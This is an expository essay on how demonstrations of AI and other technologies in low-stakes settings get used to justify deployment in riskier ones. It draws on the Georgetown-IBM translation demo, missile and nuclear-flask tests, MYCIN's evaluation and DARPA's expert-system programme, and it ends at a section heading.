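# When a demonstration in one domain is used to justify deployment in another

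## What is claimed when a demonstration is used to justify a deployment?

Organisations have often used artificial intelligence (AI) systems for risky work because those systems, or similar ones, had done well at tasks where mistakes did little harm. IBM's Watson won a television quiz, and the company then applied it to cancer care. Driverless cars finished a race across a desert before companies tried them on public streets. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, passed professional exams, and people proposed using them for legal and medical work. Each time, people had to infer from the demonstration how the system would perform elsewhere.

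Some reasoning from one task to another is unavoidable, because nobody can try a system on every task before using it on any. Success at one task is usually some evidence about another. The strength of that evidence depends on what carries over from the old task to the new one and on how the two tasks differ.

### The basic terms

A *demonstration* shows a system at work, under conditions its makers largely choose, in order to convince an audience. A shop assistant gives one by pouring oats on a square of flat carpet and running a vacuum cleaner over them. Rosental's *Formuler des promesses technologiques à l'aide de démos* (2019) follows the preparation of two technology demonstrations, one at the MIT Media Lab and one at a Silicon Valley software firm, and treats such events as a way of making promises. Stark and Marres's *Put to the Test* defines a test as an organised attempt to reveal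 properties that may be unknown, whereas the shop assistant already knows what will happen to the oats. One event can be both a test and a demonstration. A company may run a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems) to find out how good its model is, and then put the score in the launch announcement.

*Deployment* is the use of a system in real work, where its errors have consequences. The buyer deploys the vacuum cleaner by relying on it to clean the stairs at home. The *source setting* is the tasks and conditions in which people observed the system's performance, here the shop carpet with oats on it. The *target setting* is the tasks and conditions in which someone proposes to use the system, here the stairs with dog hair on them. If the machine does as well on the stairs as the shop demonstration led the buyer to expect, its performance has *transferred*.

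Hair in place of oats is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases on which people built or tested a system and the cases it meets in use. A little notation makes the effect exact. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write a system's overall performance as

performance = Σ p(x) · t(x)

where p(x) is the share of cases that are of kind x, and t(x) is 1 if the system handles that kind correctly and 0 if it does not. Say the vacuum cleaner lifts all oats and no hair. In the shop every case is oats and it scores 100%. In a house where 70% of the dirt is hair it scores 30%. The machine is the same and so is every value of t; only p has moved.

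*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where it was obtained. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, describes it as whether an evaluation generalises across environments. Nobody can judge that without knowing which other environment is meant. The oats result, for example, probably holds for rice on a neighbour's flat carpet but probably fails on the stairs.

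### A prediction and a judgement

Someone who uses a demonstration in one setting to justify deployment in another makes two claims. The first is a prediction that the system will perform about as well in the target setting as it did in the source setting. The second is a judgement that this performance would be good enough, given the consequences of errors and the available alternatives. A demonstration can provide evidence about the prediction, but it can't settle the judgement, because how much error to accept is a choice about values. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) gives the example of a law firm that sets its own ceiling of 3% defective memos, and points out that no benchmark supplies that figure.

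Predictions can be modest or sweeping. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the policy guide, describes a hypothetical system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One might conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The second conclusion may well be true, but 15 correct answers are weak evidence for it. The paper's rule is that the wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the stronger the evidence has to be.

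### System, method or name

What moves between domains may be the system itself, the method behind it, or only its name.

When the same system moves to a new domain, the audience has already watched the system it is about to use. This is common, since one language model can, as Vafa and colleagues note, both help engineers write code and summarise a doctor's notes. Confidence in the new use assumes that abilities are correlated, as they tend to be in people: someone who can do hard sums can usually do easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this assumption for ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. The model got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but its successes were unrelated to how hard people found each problem. That model is long obsolete and newer ones make different mistakes, but there is no guarantee that those mistakes follow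 human difficulty either. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, call the step from a narrow success to broad competence a "fallacy of composition". That is a bit strong, because where abilities correlate at all, a narrow success is weak evidence of broad competence.

Sometimes engineers use a method that has worked before to build a new system for the new task. The method's track record can then be useful evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that training procedures which do better across several benchmarks also tend to do better on new, real tasks. But the new system has no record of its own. Reynolds recounts how legal-research vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (made-up facts or sources) because the tools looked things up in a trusted database. When Magesh and colleagues measured two vendors' tools, they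 found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Sometimes the demonstrated system and the deployed product share only a name. A company sells a new product under a famous label, or a buyer trusts "AI" because some other AI did something impressive. According to Lack and colleagues, the computer scientist John McCarthy promoted the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s for its marketing appeal. A company's reputation is some evidence that it employs good engineers, but almost none about how often the new product will go wrong. A buyer can easily mistake one of these cases for another, because a vendor may use the same product name for the demonstrated system, a rebuilt version and something unrelated.

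### Describing a setting in five parts

Broad labels hide the differences between settings. A benchmark contains "legal tasks" and a law firm performs "legal tasks", so the score seems to apply. As a remedy, Reynolds describes any test or use by five parts:

- the *object*, meaning the thing under evaluation, including any software or human checking around the model;
- the *population* of cases, given as a rule for which cases count and not as a loose label;
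- the *conditions*, such as the instructions, the tools and the way of working;
- the *outcome* that somebody records;
- the *period*, which covers the version of the system as well as the dates.

In an invented example, a firm shows hospital managers a tool that summarises news articles, and the summaries are excellent. The managers want it to write the part of the discharge note that recounts a patient's stay for the family doctor who takes over.

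| Part | The demonstration | The proposed use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object | One version of a language model, with an article pasted in | The same version, plus software that gathers the patient's notes, new instructions, and a hospital doctor who checks and signs |
| Population | Articles of under 1,000 words from two newspapers | Every patient leaving two wards, however long the stay |
| Conditions | The firm's staff run it, one text at a time, and can retry | Many notes by many hands; a busy doctor gets one draft |
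| Outcome | Whether an editor thinks the summary covers the main points | Whether a wrong or missing drug, test result or appointment remains in the signed note |
| Period | One week in March | The following year, with updates to the model and the records system |

All five parts change, although everyone involved would say that the tool "summarises documents". A change needn't do any harm. It marks a place where somebody owes evidence that it does none. (Two studies, each sound in its own setting, may also fail to join into one argument, as Reynolds shows.)

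The change of population is the easiest to underrate. Journalists put the main points first, and Grenander, Dong and colleagues (2019) found in *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* that the summarisers of the time relied heavily on this order. One of the best, BanditSum, took more than two thirds of its sentences from the first three in the article. Even within one collection of news articles, it did much worse when the key content came late. On the 100 test articles whose key content came earliest, it scored 43 on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with about 51 for the best possible choice of sentences. On the 100 whose key content came latest, it scored 22, compared with 42 for the best possible choice.

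By contrast, *What's in a Summary?* (Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2021), a study of about 110,000 stays at a New York hospital, found that important facts were spread throughout the notes, with only slightly more near the start. An average stay produced 19 notes and nearly 12,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), which doctors summarised in about 260. Clinicians also copy a lot of text from one note to the next, so repetition, which signals importance in most documents, is a poor guide here. LexRank, a standard method that favours sentences resembling many others, barely beat choosing sentences at random.

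Adams and colleagues also adapted NeuSum, a news summariser, and trained it on hospital notes. It scored 27 for single-word overlap, compared with 17 for random sentences and 50 for sentences selected using the doctor's own summary. In a comparison by Grenander and colleagues, the original NeuSum had scored 40 on news, against a ceiling of 57. Scores from different collections are only roughly comparable, but the method seems to have kept some, but not all, of its value in the hospital.

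Those systems picked out whole sentences. Current language models write their own and may not share the same weaknesses, which should be measured on hospital records. Results from other medical texts are an uncertain substitute. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* contrasts strong performance on certain clinical summarising exercises with more mixed results for discharge summaries. At a Dutch academic hospital in April 2025, eight clinicians scored 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. Whether the model looked as good as a physician depended on the outcome measured. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that total quality scores did not differ, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's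 in 85.3%.

Even a good result of this kind may not hold later. Adams and colleagues warn that medical practice and record systems keep changing, and that a model can fail if nobody updates it.

### Why the riskier setting is different

Even if a tool performs as well in the new domain as it did in the demonstration, deploying it there may be a bad idea, because its mistakes can do more harm. Suppose the invented tool makes a serious mistake in 2% of its summaries, both in the newsroom and in the hospital. For every 1,000 summaries, the newsroom would mislead people 20 times about, say, a cricket match, while the hospital would send family doctors 20 discharge notes with wrong facts, perhaps that a patient still takes a drug the hospital had stopped.

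Someone reading a news summary can also open the article and check it, but a family doctor reading a discharge summary may not have the hospital's notes. The patient may take the wrong tablets for weeks before anyone notices, and the harm may then be hard to undo. The hospital doctor who signs the summary is supposed to catch mistakes, but Adams and colleagues point to *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated system even with checks in place. The fair comparison is with the summaries doctors write now. Adams and colleagues cite earlier research that found discharge medications missing from 2% to 40% of summaries.

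The cases can also differ. A demonstrator can choose tidy ones, while a hospital ward has to discharge all its patients, including those with hundreds of notes. Users also choose which cases to give a model, and what they have seen it do affects their choice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will score 100%. A user impressed by the second may give it all three subjects, and if they come up equally often, it will score 67%. Using nearly 19,000 survey responses on how people generalise from a model's answers, they found that this could happen with real models of the day, including GPT-4, when mistakes had serious consequences. An impressive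 demonstration can therefore make the target setting harder by encouraging people to hand over cases that the system can't do.

### Cause and justification

Whether a demonstration brought about a deployment is a historical question. Contracts, minutes, memoirs and dates bear on it, and the answer may be that the buyer had already decided, or simply wanted something cheap. Nor is it safe to assume that a display of ability sways the people who see it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant with either one function or three. Three functions made it seem more versatile, but did not reliably make it seem more intelligent or more trustworthy. (A small panel on a web page is a long way from a launch event, so this is a caution and not much more.)

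Whether the demonstration justified the deployment depends on the evidence available at the time. To judge this, one compares the five parts of the source and target settings and asks what people had reason to believe about each difference. The outcome doesn't settle the question, because a sensible decision based on good evidence can still end badly. If a hospital bought the summariser after seeing it summarise news and never had an accident, it either had other evidence or was lucky.

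## Why do demonstrations persuade beyond what they show?

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. IBM and Georgetown University had prepared the demonstration, and the *New York Times* reported it on its front page the next day. The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 words, stems and endings. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, thinks the demonstration was probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever had. It left many people believing that good automatic translation was only a few years away, though a program that small couldn't show this.

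### How the program translated a sentence

Léon Dostert, the head of Georgetown's language institute, believed machine translation needed a practical experiment to prove it feasible. His colleague Paul Garvin did the linguistic work, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. The team chose the sentences to translate in advance. Most were about organic chemistry and repeated a few patterns with different nouns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". About 20 others covered general subjects such as law, geometry and military affairs.

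Each dictionary entry held a piece of Russian, one or two English equivalents, and codes. The first code specified which rule to apply. The others were flags that the program could check when applying a neighbouring entry's rule. One rule copied out the English. The other five chose between two equivalents, swapped the order of neighbouring items, or did both, depending on the flags nearby.

One of the reporters' favourites was a sentence from geometry: "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The program produced it like this:

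| Russian | English on file | What the program does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *vyelyichyina* | magnitude | Copies the English | magnitude |
| *ugl-* | coal, angle | Looks at the next entry, finds flag 222 and takes the second equivalent | angle |
| *-a* | of | Looks back for flag 23, doesn't find it, and puts "of" before the noun | of angle |
| *opryedyelyayetsya* | is determined | Copies the English | is determined |
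| *otnoshyenyi-* | relation, the relation | Looks ahead for flag 25, finds it on the ending of the next word and takes the second equivalent | the relation |
| *-yem* | by | Looks back for flag 23, doesn't find it, and puts "by" in front | by the relation |
| *dlyin-* and *-i* | length; of | Copies the noun and puts "of" before it | of length |
| *dug-* and *-i* | arc; of | Does the same | of arc |
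| *k* | to, for | Looks at the next entry, finds flag 221 and takes the first equivalent | to |
| *radyius-* | radius | Copies the English | radius |
| *-u* | to, or nothing | Looks back for flag 23, finds it on *k* and prints nothing | (no change) |

The program assembled this sentence from parts that Garvin had designed to fit it, although other researchers complained at the time that such sentences must have been stored whole in the computer's memory. Russian has no word for "the", and it is hard to decide where English needs one. Garvin avoided this problem by entering "the relation" as a second translation of "relation", with a flag elsewhere to select it. "Is determined" was a single entry, so the program needed no verb grammar. The Russian sentences included no negatives or questions, and none had more than one clause.

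Hutchins judges that a bigger dictionary would have let the program translate more chemistry sentences, provided they kept to the same patterns. The team had written entries and codes specially for the general sentences, so a bigger dictionary would not have let the program translate more of those.

### From 250 words to a forecast

The general sentences were therefore the weakest evidence of how the program would cope with new text, but they impressed the reporters most. The *Christian Science Monitor* described them as a way to give the electronics "a real workout". The range of subjects showed only what the builders had prepared for, though it looked like a range of ability.

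The same newspaper carried Dostert's forecast that machine translation might well be achieved in important fields of several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence." The *New York Herald Tribune* added that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though Hutchins isn't sure that Dostert said so. That would multiply the dictionary by 80 and the rules by only about 17, and the demonstration provided no evidence on whether rules could grow so much more slowly than words.

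All the reporters' accounts recognised that the experiment was small, but few explained how the rules worked, so readers couldn't tell whether the sentences were a sample of what the program could do or all of it. The small scale also made the English better. Garvin chose equivalents that sounded idiomatic in those particular sentences, which is easy with two options per word and gets harder with every sentence added. According to Hutchins, many observers took the quality of the output as a sign that more work along the same lines would bring larger vocabularies and even better translations. They may also have judged the program as they would a human translator, who can usually translate other sentences too.

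### The money, and the ALPAC report

Georgetown received no official support for further research until June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The grant came from the National Science Foundation, with money from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and at the time it looked like a response to Soviet interest in the subject. Soviet researchers had seen reports of the New York event, and by early 1956 they had a prototype that followed its design in many respects. The demonstration may therefore have helped win American funding partly by prompting Soviet work. Dostert also had useful connections, since he had worked for the CIA's wartime predecessor and knew the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, well.

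Hutchins concludes that the demonstration succeeded in attracting funds, and that sponsors in the following years asked fewer questions than they should have. The demonstration was probably one of several reasons for the funding. American officials already worried about how little they knew of Soviet activities, and might well have funded some Russian translation without it. The grant did not go into extending the 1954 program. The new Georgetown team studied the program's coding for a few months and then abandoned it, so almost none of the demonstrated method carried over.

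In 1964 the agencies funding the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. In its November 1966 report, the committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to. Hutchins (1996) reviews the evidence in *ALPAC*. People had to correct the computer's output by hand, and when the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, the corrected versions took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. At an Air Force translation centre, documents put through the machine took 109 days, while those sent to outside contractors took at least 65. There was also no shortage of human translators.

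The committee printed recent output from four translation systems alongside 12 of the sentences from 1954, and said the older ones were more readable. It called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins thinks this comparison was a serious flaw, because the later systems had translated text that nobody had prepared for them and two were still experimental. The demonstration had misled people into thinking the problem was nearly solved in 1954, and in 1966 it made ten years of work on the real problem look like a decline.

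ALPAC put government spending at $20 million over the decade. Hutchins excludes computer equipment and other items and arrives at $12–13 million. ALPAC's report ended substantial American funding for about 20 years, although the Georgetown project had already lost its funding in 1963.

### Experiments and displays

In 1988 the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from displays, a distinction much like that between tests and demonstrations. Experiments often have untidy, debatable results, while specialists arrange displays to produce clear ones. Problems arise when an audience mistakes a display for an experiment.

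Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel flasks, and protesters feared what would happen in an accident. On 17 July 1984, the board laid a flask across a test track in Leicestershire and ran an unmanned train into it at 100 miles per hour. Learn reports in *Britain Deliberately Crashed a Train Into a Nuclear Flask at 100 MPH* that 1,500 guests watched from a distance. The locomotive was wrecked, and the flask lost 0.26 of its 100 pounds of internal pressure. Sir Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, told the cameras that if this didn't convince people, "they're not going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, take Marshall to have been claiming that the flasks were safe, but viewers had seen only one flask survive one collision.

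Before the train crash, the engineers had tested scale models and dropped the same flask from about nine metres so that it landed on its weakest point. Those tests failed to reassure the protesters, even though a blow to the weakest point may be a better test of a flask's limits than a spectacular crash. The board seems to have chosen the crash for its likely effect on an audience.

Collins's other example is a demonstration that went wrong. In December 1984 American government agencies crashed a remote-controlled airliner in the California desert. Its tanks held anti-misting kerosene, which contains an additive meant to stop the fuel from spraying out as a fine, easily ignited mist. The plane came down askew and burst into flames, and the fuel looked like a failure. But nobody had crashed a second airliner in the same way with ordinary fuel, and it was arguable whether a crash that departed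 from the plan was a fair trial. Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, call this kind of difficulty the *experimenter's regress*, because to know whether a test was done properly one has to know the right result, which the test was supposed to establish. Most everyday tests avoid the problem because people already agree on what a good test looks like, but they often don't agree when the technology is new.

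### The judgement of similarity

Even a well-run test is a stand-in for actual use. Trevor Pinch, Collins's co-author, argued in 1993 that engineers *project* from the test to actual use, relying on a judgement that the two are similar in the ways that matter. Any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others. The test result can't show which respects matter, so people have to decide that on other grounds. Comparing the five parts of the source and target settings is one way to make that decision explicit.

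The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how critics attacked the judgement that missile tests showed how the missiles would perform in war. American engineers estimated the accuracy of their nuclear missiles by firing them from California at Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic from ordinary silos, with no time for special preparation. Critics could accept every measurement made at Kwajalein and still deny that it applied. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, made the missiles' doubtful accuracy a campaign issue. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post on MacKenzie's article, points out that Goldwater also wanted more money for bombers.

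MacKenzie, whom Stark and Marres quote, concludes that tests are "always open to challenge" and that what counts as adequate testing is a convention among specialists. That is true, but some challenges are stronger than others. Anyone can name a difference between a test and real use, but the challenge is strong when there is reason to think the difference would change the result.

*Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008), for example, describes American trials in which an interceptor had to pick out a warhead in space by its infrared signature and collide with it. The defenders typically knew the target and the time and direction of the attack, and the decoys looked very different from the warhead in infrared. An enemy would presumably build decoys that looked like the warhead in infrared, so an interceptor that succeeded in these trials could still fail in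 a real attack.

### Confidence at a distance

MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that people who produce knowledge about a technology are often less sure of it than people who rely on it without producing it, such as managers and officials. The producers have seen the awkward results and know which choices could have gone another way. People who are hostile to the technology or committed to a rival are the least confident. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the production of the knowledge, the managers and officials sit in a trough between the other two groups.

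Collins and Pinch make a similar point with the phrase "distance lends enchantment". People far from the work depend on simplified accounts that omit most of the difficulties.

The blog post on MacKenzie's missile article fairly objects that the certainty trough combines distance from the engineers and support for a rival technology on one axis. Goldwater's doubts about missiles had as much to do with his support for bombers as with his distance from the missile engineers.

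The Georgetown case supports this. Garvin, who devised the rules, later called them "severely limited". Dostert was just as close to the project, yet a year after the demonstration he claimed that it had produced authentic translation and had shown no need for human editing. He was also responsible for finding the money. Rival researchers knew the field well and were dismissive, but they had reasons to dislike a competitor's headlines. Distance from the work explains the newspaper readers' reaction fairly well, but to explain the views of Dostert and his rivals, we also have to consider what each stood to gain.

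### What each party gets from a display

A demonstration brings the seller attention and, with luck, money. Dostert was in effect selling a research programme, and IBM could show off a type of computer it had first installed only nine months earlier. But preparing for the next demonstration can crowd out other work, as happened in the 1980s with the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an American military robot with a fixed schedule of public demonstrations.

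Funders want to see progress, and often have to show it to somebody else. By 2008 the US Congress was paying about $10 billion a year for missile defence, and a successful intercept was the plainest evidence that the money was achieving something. Even apparent success elsewhere could build support. The Patriot missile's supposed victories in the 1991 Gulf War, which later studies largely discredited, won over members of both parties. In 2005 an independent review team told the programme's managers that successful tests would also send a strong message to America's adversaries. A failed test would undermine that message, even though it may teach the engineers more.

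A public demonstration can replace a trial that the buyer would otherwise have to pay for. It also gives managers some protection, because choosing a system that everybody had seen working is easier to excuse if it fails. An organisation that already uses a technology can stage a demonstration to win over the people who have to live with it, as the electricity board did with its train. Even if nobody lies, each party can have good reasons to want an impressive event and little reason to ask how far the result applies beyond it.

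### In defence of demonstrations

A demonstration can settle whether something is possible at all. Hutchins points out that all work on machine translation was theoretical until 1954, when a demonstration showed a program that ran. Neil Macdonald, who wrote one of the better reports at the time, compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. Their machine wasn't ready for paying passengers, but the flight was a very good reason to build another aeroplane.

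Early American missile defence systems relied on nuclear warheads that could destroy a target from about a mile away. When army engineers proposed in the 1970s to do without a warhead and hit the target directly, the official who had to approve the flights was sceptical, according to Spinardi (2009), in *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence*. The first three attempts missed, but the fourth hit in June 1984. This showed that a direct hit was possible, but it was little evidence of how often one would succeed, especially against an enemy trying to prevent it.

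Realistic testing is also expensive. A missile-defence flight test cost around $100 million when Spinardi was writing, and no government would pay for a series of them without some sign that the idea could work. The translation work convinced even ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, that the National Science Foundation should fund research on language and computers at a scale where the real problems would show up. He wrote that small-scale experiments had been "seriously deceptive".

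The defence is good as long as the demonstration leads to harder tests before anybody relies on the system. In September 2000 Philip Coyle, then the Pentagon's director of testing, told Congress that the missile-defence trials so far could not have supported a decision to deploy, even if every one had succeeded. They were too early and too artificial, and nobody had designed them for that purpose. President Clinton had just put the decision off. In December 2002 President Bush ordered deployment anyway, and officials promised to improve the system as they gained experience with it. But Spinardi found that each miss became an embarrassment now that the system was supposed to be working, and that after a run of failures the managers chose less demanding tests. Coyle told Congress in 2008 that the intercept tests of the previous five years, none of which had included a decoy, had been simpler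 and less realistic than those of the five years before.

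## Why did early expert systems not lead to a general military one?

By 1983 a few *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human experts, could match specialists at narrow tasks such as choosing antibiotics. That October the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, proposed much larger ones to assist fighter pilots and help admirals manage battles. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), lists medical diagnosis, geological evaluation and locomotive maintenance among the technology's successes. DARPA then paid two companies to develop general tools for building expert systems of almost any kind, but neither succeeded.

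### Rules and an inference engine

DENDRAL, usually regarded as the first expert system, worked out the structure of molecules. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began it in the mid-1960s with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's programme (Roland and Shiman, 2002), describes how Feigenbaum's team interviewed Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi and turned their reasoning into if-then rules. Feigenbaum concluded that an expert system's success depends on the amount and quality of the expert knowledge it contains, which he called the knowledge principle.

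In the 1970s Stanford researchers built MYCIN, which advised doctors on serious infections. Like other expert systems it had two parts. The *knowledge base* held about 450 rules and 1,000 other facts, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book by MYCIN's builders. The *inference engine* was the program that applied them to a patient. A simplified rule in MYCIN's style might read:

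> IF the patient has meningitis, and the headaches began at least a week before admission,
> THEN there is some evidence (0.4) that tuberculosis is the cause.

The engine works backwards from the question it has to answer. To find out which organism is responsible, it looks up the rules that draw conclusions about organisms and checks their conditions. If it doesn't know when the headaches began, it looks for another rule that would settle the matter, and if there is none it asks the doctor. The 0.4 is a *certainty factor*, an expert's estimate of how much the evidence strengthens the conclusion. When two rules with factors a and b support the same conclusion, the engine combines them as

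a + b × (1 − a)

Two weak hints of 0.1 each therefore combine to give 0.19. MYCIN's threshold was 0.2, so those two hints alone would not have put an organism on its list of suspected organisms.

MYCIN's inference engine contains no medical knowledge. An expert can add a rule without rewriting the program, and a doctor who wonders why MYCIN requests certain information can ask to see the rule that uses it.

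### The 1979 trial of MYCIN

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten patients with infectious meningitis, a dangerous infection around the brain. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose difficult cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include at least one viral, one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case, and at most three could be viral. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a hospital doctor in training) and a medical student each used the same written summaries to recommend drugs, or none. Together with the treatment the patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case.

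Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They gave their own recommendation for each patient, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases in which most judges accepted the prescription | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
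| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80. That is better evidence that it was about as good as the Stanford specialists than that it was better. Even the best scores look low because the judges often disagreed with one another. For one patient, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges did. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

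MYCIN did well without prescribing every drug that might help. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism, but in six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

This was good evidence about the choice of drugs for meningitis. Yu and colleagues admitted that ten cases were few, though they had also tried the program on several hundred others. But all ten patients had infectious meningitis, so the trial couldn't show whether MYCIN would detect when a patient had something else. People had already examined the patients and written up the findings. And since nobody treated a patient on MYCIN's advice, the trial didn't show whether doctors would use the program or whether their patients would do better.

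MYCIN never entered routine care, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its advice. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter by its builders, explains that most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and answer 50 or 60 questions, often copying laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. This could take half an hour to an hour when the shared machine was busy. The builders also lost medical colleagues and struggled to fund further work on the program. They stopped developing it in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its knowledge badly out of date.

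### XCON in daily use

An expert system at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, fared much better. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes R1, later renamed XCON, which identified missing or unsuitable parts in customers' orders for the company's VAX computers and drew diagrams of how everything fitted together. A typical machine had about 90 components. The company used XCON regularly from January 1980 and by the mid-1980s estimated that it was saving $40 million a year.

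The first version of the program that McDermott's university delivered to Digital had about 750 rules and could handle many orders, but trained staff had to correct and extend the rules before anyone could depend on it. It helped that Digital designed the computers itself, so somebody in the company usually knew the right answer. A mistake would typically have meant a wrong or missing part.

XCON was therefore better evidence than MYCIN that an expert system could be useful in real work. But it worked from a catalogue of known parts, and its owner was willing to keep the rules up to date.

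### From MYCIN to a commercial tool

MYCIN's engine contained no medical knowledge, so its builders could remove the medical rules and keep the rest. The result was EMYCIN, a *shell*, meaning an expert system with no subject knowledge. People use a shell by adding rules for their own subject.

Those medical rules were much of what the 1979 trial had tested. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's performance to its systematic approach, but also to detailed, up-to-date knowledge from experienced clinicians. By Feigenbaum's own principle, the shell lacked the most important part of the system once those rules were removed. Each new system would need its own experts to supply rules and its own trial to show that they worked.

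Feigenbaum was on the board of IntelliGenetics, a company that sold access to a genetics program. Sales were poor, and he suggested turning EMYCIN into a general-purpose product. The company released its new shell, the Knowledge Engineering Environment (KEE), in late 1983, just as it was running out of money. It changed its name to IntelliCorp to sound more like a computer firm, and applied to DARPA.

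### What DARPA ordered

DARPA planned three applications: the Autonomous Land Vehicle, the Pilot's Associate and a battle management system for an aircraft carrier and its escorts. The Pilot's Associate would monitor an aircraft's systems, assess threats and help the pilot revise the mission plan in flight. The battle management system would infer what the enemy intended, suggest responses, simulate their results and write the operation plan. Existing expert systems averaged about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules running at 12,000 a second, and at up to five times real time.

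Faster computers could make expert systems run faster, but people still had to write the rules. According to Roland and Shiman, writing 475 rules for MYCIN had taken 20 person-years. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA therefore wanted tools that would speed up the writing and serve many applications. Roland and Shiman call the goal a "generic expert system". Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office in the mid-1980s, thought this a contradiction in terms because expertise is specific to a subject.

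DARPA's planners seem to have been undecided about whether the technology would carry over from one application to another. They wrote in one chapter that software for planning and reasoning "must be designed for each specific application", but in another they expected their work on expert systems to produce technology that was "substantially generic in nature".

DARPA received 50 proposals for work on expert systems. Both firms it chose to build general tools had grown out of Feigenbaum's circle at Stanford. IntelliCorp received about $1.3 million in 1984, and another $2.8 million for related work between 1985 and 1989. IntelliCorp promised a tool that could plan, compare hypothetical situations, explain its conclusions and revise them when the facts changed. Researchers had worked on all these abilities, but nobody had combined them in one program. Teknowledge received $1.8 million for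 the first two years of ABE, software meant to let different expert systems and other programs work together. In October 1986 DARPA's manager for the project asked for $5.4 million more.

### What the companies delivered

ABE was late and lacked much of what Teknowledge had promised. It served as a prototype for a system that compared naval campaign plans, and developers used it to model and assemble the Pilot's Associate, but Teknowledge couldn't sell it. IntelliCorp built a prototype with many of the promised abilities and put some of them into later versions of KEE. A more ambitious version, World KEE, ended up as a collection of unconnected parts. Both companies went back to writing custom systems for individual clients, and DARPA's military applications came to rely on software written for each task.

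Some of this was bad luck and bad management. Teknowledge's researchers had little experience building such complex software. In late 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office and told both firms to expect no further support for their tools after their current contracts ended. IntelliCorp's research leader left at about the same time, and his colleagues each continued working on a separate part of the problem.

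But the firms had already had about three years, and Roland and Shiman conclude that the task was impossible with what people understood then. The two failures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because both firms came from the same group and shared many of its ideas. Still, speech recognition exceeded its targets in the same DARPA programme, so DARPA's management can't be the whole explanation.

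### Brittleness

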